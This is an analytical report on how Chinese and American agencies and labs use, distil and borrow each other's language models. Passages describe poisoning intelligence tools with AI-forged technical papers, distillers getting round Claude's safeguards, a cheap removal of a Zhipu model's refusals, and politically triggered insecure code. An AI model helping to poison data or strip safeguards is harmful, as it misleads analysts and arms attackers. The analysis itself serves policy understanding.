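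Llama's terms forbid military use and espionage. Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised and dismissed the model as outdated, but it had few ways to stop people from using a model they had already downloaded. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama. Both countries' militaries could then build on the same model, though only the American military had Meta's permission.

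ChatBIT is a clear case of Chinese military researchers building on an American product, but it does not show that they copied an American intelligence tool, since the part they took was available to anyone. Other developers also mixed sources. The Chinese contractor DataExa, for example, built its Tianji military model on a platform that included Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. PLA patent applications mention models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although a mention does not prove that the inventors used the model.

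### The move to DeepSeek

References to DeepSeek spread quickly through Chinese military procurement documents after the company released its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025. Haver counted more than 150 by late May, including repeated references to the same documents. By October, China Brief (2025) had found dozens of separate procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek. That is a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts, and some advertise that their systems run on Huawei chips.

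These records do not show that military analysts use DeepSeek for intelligence. The best evidence that they do comes from TRS, which told investors that it built an open-source intelligence model on DeepSeek and supplied it to "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. TRS is describing its own product, and its whole open-source intelligence business brought in only 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) in 2024. The claim may well be true, but so little revenue doesn't suggest that thousands of PLA analysts use the model every day.

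In police intelligence work, some Chinese forces are testing DeepSeek on video surveillance and on predicting where trouble will occur, but China Brief found that officers mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

Chinese developers were soon building much the same tools on DeepSeek as they had on Llama, so losing access to American models would probably have slowed this work at first but not stopped it.

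### The order of events

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Maven begins and enters use | |
| 2019 | A contractor uses generative AI to summarise evidence on fentanyl trafficking | |
| March–April 2023 | | PLA Daily suggests using ChatGPT for intelligence |
| May 2023 | The Pentagon reportedly starts testing generative AI on open sources | |
| November 2023 | | AMS researchers assess generative AI for tracking foreign defence technology |
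| May 2024 | Thousands of analysts are using Osiris | A PLA researcher publishes a study of American military uses |
| June 2024 | | The ChatBIT paper appears |
| Early 2025 | | DeepSeek spreads through military procurement |
| June 2025 | The NGA describes its label for machine-made intelligence | |
| April 2026 | The CIA announces its first AI-generated report | |

American agencies usually came first, so most of their tools cannot be copies of the Chinese ones in the table. China could have copied American tools, and American officials gave Beijing the results of the 2019 operation, called Sable Spear, hoping it would crack down on traffickers. But secrecy makes copying unlikely in some cases. The press did not report American agencies' use of generative AI until May 2024, so Chinese developers could not have learned of it from the news before then.

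PLA researchers study how American forces use generative AI. In the May 2024 study, a researcher at the AMS War Research Institute reviewed American reorganisations, policies, tests, security measures and difficulties. The researcher described a programme by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, to use generative AI on open-source intelligence, and listed the unit's requirements, including that the tool help analysts edit and share their work and run inside the Pentagon's systems. Another PLA-linked paper examined how AI might support American "decapitation" operations against enemy leaders. Such research would be at least as useful for defending against these operations as for copying them.

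Haver thinks the researchers probably wanted to learn from American experience and adopt best practices. This reading is reasonable, since Chinese analysts have studied American open-source intelligence in this way before. But she does not connect the studies to any particular patent or purchase. The Pentagon programme also could not have started the PLA's interest, because PLA Daily was discussing ChatGPT for intelligence work at least a month before the programme began. The newspaper was reacting to a commercial product that was drawing worldwide attention.

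The NORINCO patent's list of sources closely follows the categories American agencies use, including geospatial intelligence, a term the NGA popularised in the early 2000s. The patent's stages of work also match the standard Western intelligence cycle. The Chinese engineers probably inherited a framework that began abroad. But Western manuals containing it have been public for decades, so the similarities are evidence of earlier borrowing of methods for organising intelligence, not of copying an American AI tool.

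American officials often cite China as a reason to hurry. An NGA data officer called generative AI "imperative" because adversaries were advancing. AFCEA's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, describing a race with China that "we absolutely must win." These statements suggest that China affects how fast the agencies move, but they do not show that it shaped the tools. Maven began as a response to an overwhelming volume of drone video, which suggests that the agencies would have built many of these tools anyway.

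The evidence suggests that the two sides' AI tools are similar because both build on commercial language models and both independently needed help with more material than they could read. Chinese developers also borrowed American models directly. They may have borrowed American working methods too, though nobody has documented a case of this.

### Invented facts and biased models

Language models can produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said in 2024 that such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. The ChatBIT researchers also judged ordinary language models unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence. Anthropic found the same fault in the hacking campaign, where Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did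 not work.

Officials and researchers in both countries want analysts to be able to trace a model's statements to their sources, and want people to check the results. The AMS researchers also suggested introducing the tools gradually and evaluating them. These safeguards are obvious, so their similarity is poor evidence of copying. American leaders have since become less patient. In 2024 the intelligence agencies' head of AI, John Beieler, warned against deploying tools quickly and discovering unexpected effects years later. By mid-2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was arguing that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

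Researchers at China's main police university worried in 2024 that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Communist Party's control over it. Haver is more worried about Chinese models, because a model trained on reports that already follow the Party line will repeat their errors, and developers who want military contracts have a reason to make their models politically safe. She notes that Chinese services reportedly tend to assume the worst of foreigners, so a biased model could make a crisis more dangerous.

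Bias in language models is also a political issue in the United States. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard for ideological neutrality, though the order allowed exceptions for national security systems. A model used by American analysts could also pick up bias from decades of reports that assume hostile Chinese intentions. Nobody has published a test of either country's intelligence tools for this kind of bias.

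### False documents as bait

AMS researchers warned in their November 2023 paper that a competitor could use generative AI to produce fake technical documents and mislead China as it tracks foreign defence technology. PLA Daily had raised a similar worry in 2020 about deepfakes. American officials fear that an adversary could poison the models their agencies use, and the MSS warned the Chinese public in August 2025 about false data in AI training.

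A counterintelligence service that wanted a rival to waste money on a useless radar design could have a model write a dozen papers with invented test results, vary their style and put them on websites that the rival's software searches. The software would translate and summarise them, and to an analyst they might look like the work of several independent teams reaching the same result. Forgers could do this before AI, but a convincing technical paper took an expert's time. A tool like NORINCO's, which adds new intelligence to its store in real time, would be vulnerable to this even if its training data were clean.

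Haver recommends that Western agencies prepare for Chinese services to plant such material. She points out that Chinese influence networks already use generative AI and that NORINCO's academy has patented a way to use AI video in "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to influence an adversary's thinking. Those are fair grounds for caution. Her other main reason is that Chinese institutions fear foreigners will do the same to them. This is weaker, because a country can fear a tactic without planning to use it. There is no public case of either country fooling the other's intelligence software with planted technical papers, though a successful deception would probably stay secret.

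The best protection against forged research is a source the forger cannot tamper with, such as a laboratory test of the claimed result or an agent who knows whether the research team exists. AI may therefore make human spies more valuable, even as it takes over much of the reading.

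## Chinese models trained on the outputs of American ones

A lab can copy some of what a rival's model does without stealing the model, by sending it prompts and training its own model on the replies. This is called distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of doing it without permission on an enormous scale. The accusers should have good evidence, because every prompt passes through an American company's servers, but they have published little of it.

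### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that gives the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". They start with prompts in an area where the student is weak, such as fixing software bugs. The teacher answers the prompts, and the engineers check the answers, for example by running the code, and throw out the wrong ones. They then train the student on the remaining prompts and answers, adjusting its parameters a little at a time to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If this works, the student also handles new prompts of the same kind more like the teacher does.

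Language models write one token at a time, and before each one they give every token in their vocabulary a probability. In the classic version of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns from those probabilities as well as from correct answers. Training tries to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, p) + α · τ² · KL(q_τ ‖ p_τ)

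Here p stands for the student's probabilities, q for the teacher's and y for the correct answer. H(y, p) is −log of the probability that the student gave to the correct answer, so it is large when that probability was low. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's by adding up q · log(q/p) over all possible tokens. The engineers choose α, between 0 and 1, to set the teacher's weight in training, and a temperature, τ. Raising τ above 1 evens out both models' probabilities, so the student learns more from the teacher's second and third choices. The factor τ² keeps the teacher's influence on training from shrinking as τ rises.

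Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, KL is about 0.37, and it would fall to zero if the student matched the teacher. The student would then have learned the right answer and how much less likely each wrong one is.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text. The loss is then simpler:

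L = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_t−1)

The prompt is x, and y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's reply. If the teacher writes "Canberra" and the student had given that word a probability of 0.5, the student's loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The reply doesn't show what probability the teacher gave "Sydney". Labs use the same loss to train a model on any text, so training on a reply from Claude is mathematically the same as training on a page of a textbook. Anyone who can read a model's answers can therefore train on them.

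A teacher model can also score a student model's attempts at a problem, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. The student may learn a lot from the teacher this way without seeing any answer the teacher wrote.

Reasoning transfers well from one model to another. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples made with R1, most of them worked solutions. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning directly on the same Alibaba model instead. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team got strong mathematics results from another Alibaba model by training it on just 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's models.

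Broad knowledge transfers much less well. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained several models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but closer tests showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and had improved little on tasks that the training answers didn't cover. The two findings are consistent if distillation mainly brings out abilities for which the model being trained already has the groundwork. A few thousand good examples would then improve a strong model a lot but mostly teach a weak one to sound confident.

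Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own experiments found a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, but Anthropic published no figures for this. It also warns that its safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. This is plausible, because a lab copying another model's abilities has little reason to keep its refusals.

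### The September advisory

In April 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave far more detail in a joint advisory published on 8 September.

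NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly broke the American companies' terms of use and got around rules that bar Chinese companies from using these models.

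The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They allege that Alibaba used several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models to make its Step 4 better at coding and acting as an agent. They estimate that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model by mid-2026.

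The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is hard to describe as theft.

The agencies make two larger claims. The first is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' work, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is not a very good argument. The scale shows how much the firms wanted the data, but not how good their models would have been without it, and the agencies don't report any attempt to find out.

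The advisory also claims that Beijing probably knew. It gives no evidence for this, though the NSA may well have some that it can't publish. In February, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns, according to Fox News. Both statements can be true, because Beijing could have known about the campaigns without directing them. By September, any Chinese official who followed the news knew at least of the accusations.

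The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at GPT-4o's list price in late 2024, about $10 per million tokens of output, ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, or under 2% of that figure. Distillation would have saved DeepSeek the money OpenAI spent developing a model good enough to learn from, which no one would expect DeepSeek's accounts to include.

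### Do the dates work?

Outsiders can check the advisory's most specific charge against DeepSeek. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before either of those American models was public.

But DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, so the agencies might have meant one of those. The table compares the release dates of some of the American models with those of the versions DeepSeek (2025) lists.

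| American model | Public release | Next V3 or R1 version to come out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 25 March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
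| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

If later versions are counted, the charge is possible for V3 but not for R1. The last version of R1 came out ten weeks before GPT-5 and four months before Sonnet 4.5, so no version of R1 can have been trained on outputs from the released models. V3.1 followed GPT-5 by two weeks, which left very little time to use its outputs. V3.2 appeared nearly four months after GPT-5 and nine weeks after Sonnet 4.5, so DeepSeek could have used outputs from both in V3.2's later training.

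Even so, the campaign can't have ended in mid-2025 if it included a model that came out in late September. Early access would explain the dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no obvious reason to give it to DeepSeek. More likely, the advisory combines a list of models from a longer period with dates from a shorter one.

The passage on MiniMax, which allegedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model in late 2025, contains a similar slip. M2 came out in October, before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November. The improved model could be M2.1, an update released in December.

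Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, but it would have had little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Washington was already arguing about K3 by 21 July. Moonshot therefore had at most six weeks to collect answers, train on them and release the model, which is enough for a late round of training but not for building K3 from scratch. Anthropic was best placed to confirm the government's charge, but its September report, published two days later, does not describe this happening. The report attributes other distillation to Moonshot, mostly of Opus models, and mentions Fable as a target only in an account of Z.ai's attempts. The government may have evidence from elsewhere.

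These mistakes don't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot. GPT-4o was available well before V3, and the wider accusation does not depend on Sonnet 4.5. But the agencies presumably had dated records, and a careful reader with a list of releases would have caught the mistakes. The advisory therefore seems more reliable about the general practice than about which model was trained on another's outputs.

### What the American companies report

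OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after R1 came out. In February 2026 it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and had found new ways to disguise them, according to Taipei Times (2026). That same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Yusuf Mahmood told Congress in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models.

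Anthropic has published by far the most numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese labs. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, and in September it described campaigns by seven labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
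| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime, the seventh lab, either. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. DeepSeek's total rose eightyfold between the two reports, but part of the increase could be due to Anthropic getting better at detecting DeepSeek's activity.

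*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, cautions that such counts are the companies' allegations and that nobody has verified them independently. Anthropic also has an interest because it competes with these labs and argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports.

Still, Anthropic describes evidence that would convince most people if they could see it. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a competitor to do that, although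 MiniMax might have sent some of that traffic to compare its own product with the new Claude.

DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. Copying Claude's usual answers to these questions would have been useless to DeepSeek, because Chinese law would not allow it to sell a model that gave them.

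Many of the exchanges differed from the usual practice of training a model on a teacher model's answers. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software and research model designs. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, presented Claude's replies to customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of those replies for training.

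This last practice let an American company see material that China would have wanted to keep private and that an American spy service would have had to work hard to get. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who asked what they believed was Kimi to analyse footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities. In another case, engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police thought they were using DeepSeek. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with the authorities "where appropriate", but it didn't disclose whether it had done so in these cases.

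### How much could the firms have copied?

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns language, facts and much of its programming ability from text. If the advisory's "billions" of distilled tokens means ten billion, they would equal about 0.07% of V3's pretraining text. Mixing them into that text would have made little difference.

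"Billions" of tokens is probably too low for all six firms together. Anthropic did not publish the average length of Claude's replies to Alibaba, but as a rough guide, 151 million exchanges at 1,000 tokens per reply would come to about 150 billion tokens. That would still be just 1% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, and about 0.4% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3, an earlier generation of its own models.

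The comparison is very different for the later stages of training, when a lab teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. DeepSeek reported using 1.5 million examples for these stages of V3 and about 800,000 for R1. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, that is 3 billion tokens for V3 and 1.6 billion for R1. A few billion tokens of American answers could have supplied all of those examples, and Alibaba's 150 billion would have been 50 times the V3 total.

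So the firms could have copied much of their models' behavior, but they cannot have copied most of their models' knowledge. Much of the recent progress in AI has also come from later training, especially in reasoning and in agents that write software. Anthropic found that the labs were targeting those abilities.

"Could have" matters because a lab may collect far more than it uses, and engineers would discard answers that are wrong or repetitive. Later training has also changed. DeepSeek reported that the computing budget for V3.2's later training was more than a tenth of its pretraining cost, and much of that went on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. A teacher model's answers can give it a good start, and most of its learning after that comes from those attempts. However, token counts leave out any influence through grading. DeepSeek had Claude grade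 answers against set criteria, and a grade may be a single number that affects thousands of words of the student model's output.

The agencies' "critical core" is therefore plausible for one stage of training at some of these companies, but not for their models as a whole unless the firms took a hundred times more output than anyone has reported.

### American outputs in Chinese military research

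In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 academic papers and patents on distillation by Chinese military and security-linked researchers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more cases. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports the review's findings.

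The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could work with their software code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the finished system could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship.

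Other papers in the review are less relevant than the headline suggests. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model until it could run on a drone that had lost contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Science used a similar approach on a model that recognises targets at sea. Both are military uses of distillation, but the published account doesn't identify an American model as the teacher in either case. Engineers everywhere shrink large models to fit small devices, and Chinese governments at several levels pay for such work.

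Cheung concludes that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models. Some of the papers may show this, but the two cases with a named American model are weak evidence for it. The tasks were modest: summarising code and writing sample posts. Both models were cheap, and later releases had far surpassed them. GPT-3.5 predates reasoning models. The two cases look more like researchers using whatever tool was handy, as American academics do, than an attempt to copy the most advanced American models.

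Distilled models have an obvious attraction for the PLA because they run on its own machines, where no American company can watch them or switch them off. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain weaker than the models whose outputs they were trained on. He described distillation as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system", not as independence from frontier AI.

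Chinese military researchers also worry that others will copy their models this way. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes a January paper from the PLA's Army Engineering University on how an outsider could reconstruct a model's abilities from its replies. The researchers proposed ways to hide the logic those replies reveal. American labs are working on the same defence, most likely because any model that answers questions can be copied in this way.

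### Denials, and what they leave open

Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited the model to its own innovations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company wrote that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pretraining, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers those models had written. This is believable, because by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's writing, and it would mean that some of the resemblance between the models comes from a common source. But the denial covers only that phase, while most of the accusations concern later training and the strongest of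 them concern 2026.

Two Chinese ministries responded to the advisory rather differently. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry called on Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's AI progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the issue mainly as one that Washington has used to align Congress and the administration on a shared agenda.

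The Commerce Ministry is right that everyone distils. Anthropic calls the method legitimate and says that frontier labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American developers learn from Chinese models too. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) mentions that Nvidia trained Nemotron on DeepSeek's outputs. But DeepSeek's licence allows this, while Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and forbids competitors to train on it. The ministry's reply doesn't address the American complaint, which is about permission and deceit.

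Permission affects whether a lab did wrong in training on another model's answers, but not how much its own model learned from them. The accusers disagree about how much Chinese labs' progress depends on American models. Just Security, an American legal and policy journal, concludes that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Mahmood goes further and describes R1 as the product of a distillation attack. The evidence cited is DeepSeek's statement that it used external data, which could have come from almost anywhere.

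Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants Washington to punish Chinese labs for fraud, but thinks distillation explains less of their progress than many officials would like to believe. He thinks R1's breakthrough came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its swarms of cooperating agents at home.

Some Chinese advances could hardly have come from an American model's answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to make rereading long documents cheap, and that it charges $0.003 per million tokens off-peak for text the model has already processed. Claude's replies don't reveal how Anthropic's servers store what Claude has read. Chinese engineers could ask Claude for general advice on such a design, as Alibaba's did, but that is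 more like hiring a consultant than copying a product.

Copying alone doesn't easily explain the timing either. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's data, Chinese models closed most of the gap between September 2023 and January 2025, then fell somewhat further behind during 2025, when the alleged distillation campaigns were well under way. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the Chinese labs might have fallen further behind without distillation. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't show how much of the progress came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

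Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and another model can pick it up by training on that text. A published test for watermarks that outsiders could repeat would be the best evidence yet of which models learned from which. But Bessent may have been using the word loosely, and even a genuine watermark would show only that a lab had used text from American models, not how much that text had improved its own model.

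A lab could measure that by training the same model twice, with and without the American answers. Only the Chinese labs could run this experiment on their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. American countermeasures may provide a rougher measure. Claude's customers now see a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, and the September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's staff tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the protection weaker. As long as one strong American model remains easy to distil, little can be learned from the others' defences. If they all become hard to distil and the Chinese labs fall further behind, the increase in the lag will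 give some idea of how much distillation had helped them. Fedasiuk guesses that stopping it would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

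## American use of Chinese models and methods

American companies use models from Chinese labs, usually with the labs' permission. A company can download an open-weight model, train it further on its own data and sell the result, often without paying the developer. American researchers also use training methods that Chinese labs have described in papers.

### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor is an American AI coding platform made by Anysphere. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how its research team made its flagship model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The team compared possible starting models on their knowledge of programming, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

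Cursor then continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code. It started with passages of up to 32,000 tokens and later raised the limit to 256,000 so that the model could work on large projects. Next, it used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each of a set of realistic programming tasks several times, and training favoured the attempts that produced correct, concise code. Cursor also penalised annoying habits, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

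Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs. Cursor considers this score comparable to those of the best systems, but it doesn't show how much Kimi and Cursor each contributed.

Cursor sells Composer 2 under its own name, and its use of Kimi became public only after an independent developer identified the model. Moonshot licenses Kimi for commercial use but asks the makers of the largest products to display the model's name. Moonshot later said Cursor's use was authorised.

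### The congressional report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of the China committee and Andrew Garbarino of the homeland security committee, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Anysphere, Airbnb and the food-delivery company DoorDash.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely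 American companies use these models.

The chairmen accept that Chinese models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading ones. In a ranking they cite, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The evidence about the three companies is good because it comes from their own documents and briefings. But the chairmen picked these companies as examples, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. The chairmen also argue for restrictions. In the headline of its press release for the findings, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China says that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". The 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an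 "AI bill of materials" listing the models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A Chinese developer also can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, and the committees accept that running the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

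Researchers cited by the committees also found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company that put such code into its products might not notice the flaws. The committees report that removing most of the safeguards from a model by Zhipu (Z.ai) cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is worrying, but banning companies such as Airbnb from using Chinese models would not stop hackers from downloading them.

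The chairmen see the releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The House Homeland Security Committee points to a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China chose this approach because the country is more limited at the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing models was more a matter of culture than of business and helped attract talented people. The strategic and cultural explanations could both be right, since Beijing may have adopted a practice that companies started for their own reasons.

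### How much Americans use Chinese models

Several counts suggest that Chinese models now lead among open-weight models, but the counts differ on the size of the lead. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. In February 2026, 70% of the new adapted models on the site were based on a Chinese model.

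*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Chinese developers had a much narrower lead, with 17.1% of recent downloads to American developers' 15.8%. The House committees put the Chinese share at 41% over the year before their report.

These figures are worldwide, so they don't measure American use of the models. Automated systems also download the same small models repeatedly, and a company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits. They also have a policy interest, since their project promotes American investment in open models.

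OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, counts tokens, which are better evidence of actual use than downloads. The three most used models there in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. However, OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

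Researchers use Chinese models heavily too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers on language models that used a single model family, 22% used Qwen and 0.7% used OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese researchers presumably wrote many of these papers, so the American share of this use is again unclear.

### American data for Chinese labs

The chairmen also found that American companies help supply training data for Chinese models. These companies hire people to write and check examples for AI labs. Some also build practice environments, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score.

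Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The committees repeat the figure without confirming it, and no separate estimate exists for the practice environments.

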